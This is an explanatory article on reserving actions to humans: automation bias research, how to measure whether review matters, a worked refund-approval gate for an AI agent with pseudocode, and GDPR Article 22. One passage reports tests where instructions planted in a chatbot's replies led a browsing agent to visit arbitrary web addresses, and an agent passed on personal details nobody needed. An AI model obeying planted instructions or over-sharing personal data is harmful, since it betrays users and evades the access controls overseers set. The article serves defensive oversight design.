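# Actions reserved to humans: how human-in-the-loop requirements for AI systems are built and where they fail

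## What it means to reserve an action to a human

A reservation rule is a legal, organisational or software rule under which an action may take effect only after a person in a named role has intervened. Banks and hospitals required second signatures and countersigned prescriptions long before they had computers. Such rules matter more now that organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler scoring software to prepare decisions about people. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Companies also write their own rules, and programmers build them into software that can hold an action back until somebody approves it. All of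 these are usually called "human in the loop", although some of the arrangements are quite different.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications by computer. When the system recommends refusing an application, a draft letter goes into a queue, and the bank's rule requires a loan officer to confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. The officer opens the file, looks at the score, and confirms or overturns the refusal. The rule specifies the action (sending a refusal), the role (a loan officer) and the moment (before the letter goes out). It does not specify how long the officer should look, what the officer can see besides the score, or how the officer's manager will react if the officer disagrees with the system forty times in a week.

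### Three positions for the human

The bank could give its officer any of three roles. With approval before release, each letter stays in the queue until the officer acts on it. This is "human in the loop" in the strict sense, and the queue is a release gate, the point where a prepared action waits for a person to approve, change or refuse it. With monitoring, often called "human on the loop", the system sends letters automatically while the officer watches and can stop it. With review on request, the letters also go out automatically, and the officer reopens a file only when an applicant asks.

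Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such arrangements by the person's causal role. They call a person constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and corrective if the process finishes by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. One test is to suppose that the officer is off sick and nobody steps in. Under approval before release, no refusals go out, and the bank soon finds out because applicants ring to ask what is happening. Under the other two arrangements, every refusal goes out, including the wrong ones, and the bank sees no sign of a problem.

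On an influential scale of automation levels from 2000, a level-five system acts only if the human approves, while a level-six system acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale makes this look like one more small step, when the human's role has changed in kind. The sick officer is a good reason to agree with them, because if the officer doesn't respond, a level-five system won't act and a level-six system will.

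Review on request fits their scheme less neatly. The reviewer is corrective, since the process runs without one, but the correction comes only after the letter has taken effect, and only if the applicant requests it. Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can intervene before an individual output takes effect, however many hours that takes. If a day's letters wait overnight for a supervisor's check, the supervisor can still save each applicant from a mistake, whereas a weekly audit of letters already sent can only improve the following week's letters.

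The three positions guard against different harms. Approval before release suits actions that are hard to undo, because the action stays blocked even when the human is absent. Its weakness is that people may approve out of habit. Monitoring suits faults that show up only across many cases, such as a sudden jump in refusals from one district, which an officer confirming letters one by one could easily miss. It fails where a system acts faster than anyone can react. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, where a person can usefully intervene only beforehand, by adjusting the settings. Review on request brings in the applicant, who knows the case best and has the strongest motive to get it right. But it misses everybody who does not understand the letter or has no time to contest the decision, and it will almost never catch an error in the applicant's favour, because people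 do not appeal when they are given a loan.

If the bank requires an officer to confirm refusals but lets approvals go out unchecked, the officer is a gate for refusals and at most a monitor for approvals. A bank that advertises a human in the loop should therefore have to say which actions it means.

### Why anyone would want the rule

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a lawmaker might put a person into an automated process. Several have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down or preserving a job. For the loan, the reasons that matter most are catching errors, holding someone accountable and respecting the applicant's dignity.

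The errors a human might catch include wrong facts, biases reproduced from the system's data, and generally sound rules applied to cases they don't fit. Crootof and colleagues describe a medical risk tool that assumes blood transfusions are available, so it errs for a patient whose religion forbids them. A lending system could make the same kind of mistake with an applicant whose income dipped during a year of parental leave. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied how bank staff and automated processes share lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in such ambiguous cases.

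Accountability means that someone answers for refusing an application and can bear the blame or liability. Dignity is harder to define. The idea is that an important decision about someone's life should come from a person who can see them as a person too. Some people hold this even where a machine would decide just as well.

A rule can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose the officer telephones every applicant, listens, explains the refusal properly and then always confirms it. The applicants have had a hearing of a kind, but just as many refusals are wrong. Suppose instead that a second officer re-examines files and corrects hundreds of mistakes without any applicant speaking to anyone. That improves accuracy but, on most accounts, does nothing for dignity. The worst case is an officer who signs without the information or the authority to do otherwise. The signature gives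 the bank someone to blame and does nothing for the applicant. Such review, which exists in form but involves no real examination or power to change the outcome, is called nominal review. Ben Green, who has studied oversight policies for government algorithms, worries that it does harm by making faulty systems look legitimate.

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely state which purpose they want the human to serve. Without knowing that purpose, nobody can judge whether adding the human worked.

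### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The rule catches errors only if the officer notices them, and psychologists have doubted for decades that people in this position do. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that same operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, including emergencies. Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade from disuse. Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

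The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a plant installs a computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the computer has decided well. She calls this "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge, at some higher level, whether the result seems acceptable.

Not all of this applies to the bank. The half-hour limit applies to people watching for rare events, so it affects the monitor more than the officer at a gate, who gets a new case every few minutes. The loss of skill affects both. An officer who has spent five years confirming recommendations has not assessed an application from scratch in that time, and a colleague who joined after the system was introduced may never have done so.

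Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, or to miss what it fails to flag. In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error, and measures both. In one experiment, 80 students worked through simulated flights containing 100 events that needed a response. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right.

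On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen. The aid still improved performance over the whole session, with aided students giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others.

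In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did attaching a reminder to verify to every message or telling participants in training that they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omissions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The two results are compatible if "prevent" means eliminate, since 2.59 out of six is still a lot. Skitka's participants were students using a joystick, not loan officers, but a bank would probably first try a second signature and an on-screen reminder,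 which resemble the remedies that made no significant difference.

### How to tell whether review matters

The easiest figure to get is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or refuse. A bank can calculate it from its own records. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of cases would look suspicious, but otherwise the figure is not very informative.

Suppose the system makes 10,000 loan decisions and 500 of them are wrong. Reviewer A reverses 200 decisions, of which 100 were wrong. That removes 100 errors, but the other 100 reversals turn right decisions into wrong ones, so 500 errors remain. Reviewer B also reverses 200, of which 180 were wrong. That removes 180 errors and adds 20, so 340 remain.

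| | Decisions reversed | Of these, wrong | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Reviewer A | 200 | 100 | 2% | 500 |
| Reviewer B | 200 | 180 | 2% | 340 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A, who may have worked hard, was no more accurate than someone who approved every decision without opening a file. For yes-or-no decisions, if a reviewer reverses R decisions, of which c were wrong, errors fall by c and rise by R − c, a net reduction of 2c − R. That is 0 for A and 160 for B. Review reduces errors only when more than half of the reversals are of wrong decisions. A low override rate can therefore come from a careless reviewer or from a careful reviewer of a very good system, while a high one may come from a bad system or a prejudiced reviewer.

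The sum gives every error the same weight, though errors are seldom equal. Refusing a reliable borrower and lending to someone who cannot repay harm different people in different ways, and a bank that cares more about one of these errors would have to give it more weight.

To work out c, the bank has to know which decisions were wrong, and with loans it often cannot. It eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. The bank could ask experienced staff to decide a sample of files again without seeing the system's recommendation. It could also plant files with known answers among the real ones, much as Skitka planted false instructions. Bainbridge gives a reason to do this sparingly, since operators stop trusting a computer that seems to fail more often than it does.

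The alternative is to compare outcomes with and without review. Michigan's unemployment agency inadvertently made this possible when it used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began to take money from wages and tax refunds if no answer came. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the fraud findings made without a human were wrong. Even when a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The gap suggests that the reviewers did some good, but this was not a trial, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest.

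*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's research centre, offers a cleaner comparison. In its experiment, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how each had performed. About a third of the professionals chose alone, a third had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that used both.

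The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and the discriminatory system's advice biased their choices against women and Italians. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice they were given, but they departed from it so often, partly to suit their own preferences, that they earned no more than the group without advice. The researchers built the systems from the same applicants' data, which somewhat overstates how well the systems perform. Rejecting useful advice too often is the opposite of automation bias, and it would have produced an override rate that looked healthy. The researchers could detect it only because they had a group without AI for comparison and knew how the applicants had performed.

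Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use their title word to mean offering "human in the loop" as reassurance with no evidence that the human has any effect. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. The combination lost performance when the AI was better than the people and gained when it was not. A bank that bought its scoring system because it predicts repayment better than the loan officers do therefore has some reason to expect that human confirmation will add errors, whatever it does for accountability or the applicant's dignity.

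## How software holds back an action until a person approves it

The loan officer could stop a refusal only because the letter waited in a queue until somebody dealt with it. Small choices in how programmers build that queue determine whether the officer's approval controls anything. In an invented example, an online furniture shop handles complaints with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out several steps by itself. The agent can look up orders, read messages and prepare a refund of any size. Refunds up to €500 go out without anyone looking at them, but a finance manager has to approve anything larger before the payment goes out.

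Two public documents cover most of what the shop needs. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, is a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems. Its August 2025 release, 5.2.0, did not change the access rules that matter here. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for companies that deploy agents. The current version, 1.5, came out in May 2026 and was updated in June. The NIST catalogue has no rules specific to agents yet. NIST is adapting it to AI, but in October 2026 the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed agents only among its proposed topics. (A September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) For now,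 anyone building a gate for an agent has to apply rules that NIST wrote for people and ordinary programs.

### From request to payment

A customer reports that the sofa she bought for €1,150 arrived with a torn seat, and the agent prepares a full refund. It submits the request on a form with fixed fields for the order number, the amount and the reason, because a program can check a number in a field far more reliably than a number in a sentence. IMDA recommends strict input formats of this kind. A program called the gate receives the form and classifies the action from its fields. A refund is a known type of action with a known limit. The gate would refuse any action for which nobody had set a policy, such as changing a customer's bank details.

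Next, the gate compares the amount with the limit. The comparison runs in ordinary code, outside the language model, and the agent cannot edit it. The code adds any earlier refunds on the same order to the amount, because the manager's authority covers the total refunded on the order. The code rejects some requests without asking a manager, such as a refund larger than the price paid, because no judgment about the sofa could make them correct.

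The sofa refund is above the limit, so the gate holds it as a fixed record of the specific order, bank account and amount (€1,150). If the gate held only a description, such as "refund for torn sofa", the manager could approve it expecting one amount and the shop could pay another.

The gate then picks a reviewer. NIST describes role-based access control, in which permissions belong to a job and people get them by holding it, so the gate looks for any current finance manager other than the person who started the request. Excluding that person follows the principle of separation of duties, which gives connected tasks to different people so that nobody can commit an abuse alone. When an agent is involved, it can be harder to tell who started a request. IMDA advises recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. If a finance manager asked the agent to prepare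 a refund for a friend, that manager started the request, even though the agent filled in the form, and a different manager has to review it.

The reviewer needs enough information on the screen to be able to disagree. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, to state the risk and to leave out long logs. In one of its case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. Before a database backup, for example, it tells the user where the copy will go and that the original will not change. This helps users who cannot read the command, but they are then relying on the system's own account of what it is about to do, and IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The shop can reduce this problem by showing the reviewer the order, the payment, the customer's photographs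 and the returns policy from its own records, with the agent's reason next to them and labelled as the agent's.

Showing the evidence on the screen doesn't guarantee that the manager will catch a mistake. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions while the correct reading was in front of them. For large refunds, the shop could hide the agent's figure until the manager has entered one. This takes longer, but the manager has to work out a figure before seeing the agent's.

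In the sofa case, the manager looks at the photographs and sees a small tear along a seam. The customer has written that she would be happy to keep the sofa and have it repaired, and the shop's policy in that situation is to refund part of the price, here €600. The manager can approve, change or refuse the request, and changes it to €600. By setting the figure, the manager has become one of the people who started the request, so a strict gate treats the change as a new request and sends it to another finance manager. A more relaxed shop might let managers reduce an amount without a second approval. This saves staff time and protects the shop's money, though the customer might think a reduction deserves as much checking as an increase.

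Once the second manager approves, the gate passes the record and the approval to the payment service, which checks that they match. An approval for €600 to one account is not valid for any other amount or account, and it works only once.

If nobody answers within a working day, the gate does not issue the refund. IMDA recommends denial by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This works for refunds because a late payment is easier to put right than a wrong one, but it would be a bad rule where delay is dangerous. NIST tells organisations that require two approvals to consider what happens when public safety needs an immediate response. It separately describes an audited override, probably unnecessary for a furniture shop, which lets specified roles bypass an access rule in defined circumstances, such as a threat to life, and leaves a record.

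Even in the shop, refusing by default can leave the customer without money she is owed. The gate should therefore record "no answer" separately from "refused" and send unanswered requests to someone who can follow them up. If the agent told her that her claim had failed, it would be reporting a decision that no one had made.

Each of these steps writes to a log. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, advises in its guide to human oversight that systems record both the action they proposed and the one that took effect. Here those are €1,150 and €600, and both figures are needed to calculate an override rate later. IMDA adds that records of failures should be impossible to delete. NIST would also have different staff administer access permissions and the audit. In the shop, neither the finance managers nor the agent can edit the log.

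In simplified code, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
request_refund(order, amount, reason, started_by):
    action = fixed_record(order, order.account, amount)
    log("requested", action, reason, started_by)

    if amount + earlier_refunds(order) > order.price_paid:
        return refuse(action, "more than the customer paid")
    if not needs_manager(action):
        return pay(action, approval = none)

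    reviewer = pick("finance manager", excluding = started_by)
    send(reviewer, action, evidence(order), reason)
    answer = wait_for(reviewer, at_most = one_working_day)
    log("answered", action, reviewer, answer)

    if answer is APPROVE:
        return pay(action, approval = answer)
    if answer is CHANGE:
        return request_refund(order, answer.amount, answer.reason,
                              started_by + reviewer)
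    return refuse(action, answer or "no answer in time")

needs_manager(action):
    return action.amount + earlier_refunds(action.order) > 500

pay(action, approval):            # runs inside the payment service
    if needs_manager(action) and not covers(approval, action):
        return refuse(action, "no valid approval")
    transfer(action)
    log("paid", action, approval)
```

`covers` returns true only if a finance manager who did not start the request approved this exact record in time, and the approval has not been used before. `refuse` writes its reason to the log. A request above the limit reaches `pay` only with an explicit approval. No answer, a refusal and an unreadable answer all lead to the last line of `request_refund`. The payment service repeats the check on the limit, so a programming mistake in the first function would not by itself release money.

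### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

The shop could instead have told the agent in its instructions never to pay more than €500 without a manager's approval. A good model would nearly always comply, but the instruction is only one influence on what it does. A language model works out its next step from everything in its input, including the customer's messages and any documents it has opened.

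IMDA reports some findings from tests that Google and several Singapore government agencies ran on agents that operate a web browser. Instructions that the testers planted in a third-party chatbot's replies sometimes led one agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. Another agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, included personal details the application did not need in a significant number of cases. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had. This agent misunderstood the job without being attacked, and an agent could misunderstand a sentence about €500 too.

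In the shop's design, the agent has no access to the payment service and can only submit a request to the gate. It therefore has no means of sending €1,150 to anyone, whatever text it reads and however it interprets that text. IMDA likewise recommends using access controls, where possible, to stop an agent from calling a tool, rather than relying on a prompt that asks it not to. It also points out that prompts vary between users, while a rule in the system applies to everyone.

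The underlying principle, least privilege, is much older than AI agents. Each user gets only the access needed for the task, and NIST applies this to programs as well as people. NIST also warns that when software runs with more privileges than its users have, those users indirectly gain the extra privileges. For example, if customer service clerks may not pay out €1,150 but their agent can, any clerk who can type a request to the agent could get the payment made. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

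Conventional access rules mostly govern who may read or change which data. Agents also need what Darapaneni, K and D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call action control, which limits the tools an agent may use and the actions it may take, and is applied at the moment it acts. They also insist on separating a recommendation from a decision and a decision from its execution. In the refund gate, the agent recommends €1,150, two managers agree on €600, and the payment service makes the transfer.

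A Hong Kong company, Terminal 3, has built a strict version for its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that sets out which employee records it may use, the rules for expense claims and a limit on the total bank transfer. A sealed area of the computer's hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent works with reference codes and never sees salaries or bank details. IMDA's account of the system gives no figures for the errors the checks have stopped.

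Code can only enforce rules about things it can check. An amount, an account number and a job title are easy to check, but deciding whether a photograph shows a torn seat or a crease takes judgement. IMDA accepts that a model-based safeguard may work best for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as harmful content. In the shop, the code can guarantee that a manager gets to decide about the sofa, but not that the decision is a good one.

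### Which actions to reserve

If a manager had to approve everything the agent did, including every order lookup, the shop would gain little from using it. The usual reasons for reserving an action are that it is hard to undo, involves a lot of money or seriously affects somebody. IMDA's examples include deleting data permanently, making payments, sending messages to outsiders and taking final decisions in medicine or law. It also lists unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. The shop might ask a manager to review a €480 refund, even though it is under the limit, if refunds on that product are usually about €60.

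Refunds show why one criterion is rarely enough. Every refund is hard to undo, even €15 for a broken lamp, because the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money. If irreversibility were the only criterion, a manager would have to review every refund. The value limit is meant to pick out the ones worth a manager's time.

The limit does not protect customers, however. If the agent wrongly rejects a €900 claim, no manager sees the request because no payment takes place. The shop checks only for errors that cost it money, much as a bank might check only its refusals or only its approvals. A shop that took customers' interests seriously would also require a manager's approval for large rejections, and certainly for any decision to close a customer's account for suspected fraud.

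Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its own IT support tickets by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether it was realistic for a person to check each step. IMDA reports the result:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
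| 30% | Corrections to the accounts structure, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose, then wait for an engineer to sign off |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Besides automating an action or gating it, a company can keep the agent out of it, as the 10% illustrates. The 60% is more debatable. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, and an administrator can indeed withdraw access in seconds, but the wrong person may already have read the files. IMDA makes a related point about actions that trigger later obligations, such as entering into a contract. It is safer to ask whether the company can undo the consequences than whether it can undo the action.

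CodeBuddy, which software engineers use all day, takes the same approach in its default settings. It reads files without asking but requests approval before it edits a file, runs a command or fetches something from the internet. For outside tools, the user or organisation can set rules to allow, ask or deny. Users can also change the default permissions for each project, loosening them for an internal documentation site or tightening them where the agent can reach passwords or live systems. IMDA says the settings are flexible because people tire of approval requests. As a result, the person slowed down by an approval requirement may also be the one who sets it. In the shop, by contrast, neither the agent nor the customer-service staff can change the €500 limit.

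Someone still has to be able to change the refund limit, though, and changing it has more effect than approving any single refund. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a control in the NIST catalogue, includes an option that requires changes to selected parts of a system to be approved by two people with the expertise to judge whether the changes are correct. The shop would do well to apply this to changes in the limit, even if one manager can approve the refund for a sofa.

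### One approver or two, one refund or forty

NIST defines dual authorisation, also called two-person control, as a mechanism that requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before it goes ahead. The basic refund gate doesn't meet that definition because the agent that prepares the refund isn't an authorised individual, so only one person, the manager, has judged the refund. EU law does require two people to separately confirm some face-recognition matches.

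NIST says dual authorisation is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. A dishonest manager would need an accomplice, and NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair doesn't always work together. It is less certain whether a second approver also catches honest mistakes. If each manager misses 40% of wrong refunds and they judge separately, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second manager sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the share missed by both stays close to 40%. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no significant difference, which is a reason to expect a result nearer 40% unless the gate hides each reviewer's answer from the other.

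The second approver also increases wrongful refusals. If each manager wrongly refuses 5% of proper refunds and both must agree, nearly 10% of proper refunds fail. Using two managers also takes twice as many hours. The shop could reasonably require two managers for refunds above, say, €5,000 and one for smaller refunds.

Another way to save effort is to let one approval cover many actions. With Terminal 3's credential, the director approves a whole month's payroll before the agent has calculated anything. The ceiling is base salary plus a margin, so it will stop a grossly inflated total but not a payroll that swaps two employees' overtime. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires when the working session ends, while permission for a type of command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can ask again when a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

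Batch approval makes sense for refunds that depend on the same fact. Suppose a supplier admits that forty identical tables left the factory with cracked legs. The manager has one question to settle, so forty separate approvals would add nothing useful. The gate should still store the exact list of orders, accounts and amounts, and a forty-first table would need a new approval. If the batch instead contains forty unrelated complaints, the manager sees a total of €31,000 and a long list, and would have to open each one to find the refund that is wrong. A batch view does make a sudden run of claims from one warehouse easier to notice than single requests do, but the shop can get that from a daily report with no approve button.

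### Forty hours of work for sixteen hours of staff

Suppose the shop has a busy year and the agent submits 400 requests a day above €500. Reviewing a request properly takes six minutes, because a manager has to open the order, look at the photographs, check the policy and decide. That makes 40 hours of review a day. The shop's two finance managers each work eight hours, so even if they do nothing else, they have only 2.4 minutes per request.

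The managers could still insist on six minutes per request. They would get through 160 a day, and the other 240, or 60%, would go unanswered and therefore unpaid under the default rule. Customers would rightly complain, and the managers would be the visible cause. Two people can clear the queue only by reading less, and nothing in the gate prevents this. The gate would still work as its programmers intended, with a valid approval from the right role behind every payment, but the review would become nominal.

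IMDA suggests that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and that short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. Response times are more useful here because the override rate is ambiguous, while an average of 2.4 minutes for a six-minute job needs explaining. But a manager can leave a request open while answering email, so a long response time is weak evidence of careful review.

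AESIA concedes that approving every action is often impossible at high volume, yet says it is the level of oversight usually recommended for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, even when the volume is high. IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything an agent does impractical at scale and asks organisations to choose significant checkpoints. A furniture refund is almost certainly not a high-risk use under the Act. Where the stakes are higher, AESIA's position seems right in principle, but the organisation has to budget for the hours that approval takes.

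The simple remedy is more staff. Five people working eight hours each could cover the forty hours of review, but with no slack for a busy morning or a sick colleague. Six people would spend about 83% of their time on review, which is more realistic. If every request needed two approvers, the shop would need twice as many people.

Requiring approval for fewer actions saves wages. Suppose 250 of the 400 daily requests are for between €500 and €1,000, averaging €700. Raising the limit to €1,000 leaves 150 requests, or 15 hours of review, which two managers can just about handle. But €175,000 a day then goes out without review. If 2% of those refunds are wrong, the shop loses €3,500 a day on five refunds. Reviewing all 250 would take 25 hours and cost €1,250 at €50 an hour. On money alone, reviewing them is therefore worthwhile only if it stops more than about 36% of the wrong refunds by value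 (1,250 ÷ 3,500), and somewhat more after counting the proper refunds that managers refuse by mistake. The percentages are invented, but a shop could find its own by thoroughly checking a random sample of past refunds.

The shop might also make the action less dangerous, so that it no longer needs approval. According to IMDA, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let users run coding agents in a sandbox to reduce the load on people approving commands. A sandbox is a sealed-off part of the computer, where some commands can run without a request each time. Similarly, the shop might schedule mid-sized refunds for the next day and let a manager cancel any that look odd. The manager would then monitor payments instead of approving them, so if the manager is away, the money goes out.

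All these calculations depend on how many wrong refunds a manager catches. The shop can measure this by planting requests it knows to be wrong, such as a refund for an item the customer never returned, and counting how many the managers stop. AESIA calls its version a forced error mode and uses it to test and train reviewers before a system goes live. In its example, the software proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one.

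AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because deliberate errors in a live system could cause real ones. That restriction seems right for insulin. For refunds, the shop can make planted cases harmless in the live queue by having the payment service reject them whatever the manager answers. Live testing is useful because a manager who knows it is a test day will read more carefully than one with 200 requests to clear by five o'clock, and the shop needs to know how well managers check requests under that workload. Managers should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are. There should be few of them, because Bainbridge warns that operators lose trust in a computer that seems to fail too often.

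A small test, however, gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If managers catch 9 out of 20 planted errors, the rate is 45%. The usual margin of error, about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of cases, is then 22 points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 67%, so the shop can't tell whether it clears the 36% it needs. If managers catch 90 out of 200, the range narrows to between 38% and 52%, all of it above 36%. Collecting 200 cases takes five working weeks at eight planted cases a day. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, the test will overstate the managers' catch rate.

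The same method can test the assumption that a proper review takes six minutes. For some weeks, the shop could reduce each manager's load to allow six minutes per request, then compare the catch rate with the rate at 2.4 minutes. If managers catch far more with the extra time, the shop has a reason to hire. If the rates are about the same, slower review of the same screens isn't helping, and the money would be better spent on improving the evidence managers see or reducing the agent's mistakes.

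## GDPR Article 22: the right to a human in automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR limits the decisions that a lender in the European Union may leave entirely to a computer, whereas the furniture shop wrote its own refund rule and could drop it at any time. The article has applied since May 2018. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and protects the person the data describe.

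Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances, health or behaviour. Ending a housing benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

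Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. A controller may automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Consent can be hard to rely on because people must give it freely, and an applicant who can't get a loan any other way has little choice.

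Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, except with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, which could mean that it protects only people who know about it and object. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until 2018, read it as a general prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. A bank that automates refusals therefore has to fit one of the exceptions before it sends the first refusal, even if nobody complains. Breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,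 whichever is higher.

### Where the rule came from

The rule on automated decisions goes back to France's data protection act of January 1978. Under the act, courts could not use an automated profile, even in part, as the basis for a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision. People could also find out and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing that affected them.

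The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the "sole basis" test. Article 15 covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it worried that a computer's result seems so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission was essentially describing automation bias, but the directive applied only where no human took part in the decision, so it did not cover the cases that worried the Commission.

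Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed the wording in 2014, holding that a credit score was not an automated decision if a person made the final decision based on it. The GDPR kept the word "solely" but dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects, and it added consent as an exception. It also made human intervention a minimum safeguard, where the directive had mentioned only arrangements for people to put their point of view.

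### One refusal and two kinds of reviewer

Human involvement has different effects under Article 22 depending on when it happens. If a person takes a real part before a bank decides on an application (approval before release), the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply. If the bank automates the decision, one of the conditions is that a person must look at the case again when the applicant asks (review on request).

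Suppose a woman asks an online bank for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank's system gives her 540 points, and the cut-off is 560. Its data include the previous tenant's unpaid €240 phone bill, which a credit agency has linked to her address. Without the bill she would score 585.

If the bank requires a loan officer to confirm refusals, the officer may notice that the bill carries a different name, ask the applicant about it and approve the loan. But the officer may miss the name, weigh the bill with the rest of her file, and refuse. Because a person made the decision after a genuine review, Article 22 does not entitle her to a second look or a chance to contest it, even though the result is wrong. She can still use her general GDPR rights to ask for her data, demand a correction and complain to the data protection authority, but none of these obliges the bank to reconsider the loan.

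If the bank uses no officer and can rely on the contract exception, it can lawfully refuse her in seconds, but it has to tell her that it automates such decisions. When she writes back that the bill isn't hers, an employee with the power to change the outcome has to consider her explanation together with the file. Once the bill is removed, her score rises to 585 and she gets the car.

An applicant can therefore be worse off with an inattentive officer than with no officer at all. But automation is better only for people who write back, and someone who doesn't know about the phone bill may conclude that the bank has judged her finances correctly.

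The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem for consumer loans. Its rules, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, give borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, without Article 22's condition that the decision be based "solely" on it. Borrowers can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, so an applicant refused by a loan officer could still have the decision reviewed. The directive does not cover decisions about jobs or benefits in which a computer played a part.

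### When the score is the decision

Lenders often buy a credit score instead of calculating one. In Germany the best-known supplier is SCHUFA, a private credit agency. A lender turned down a borrower, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete any that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

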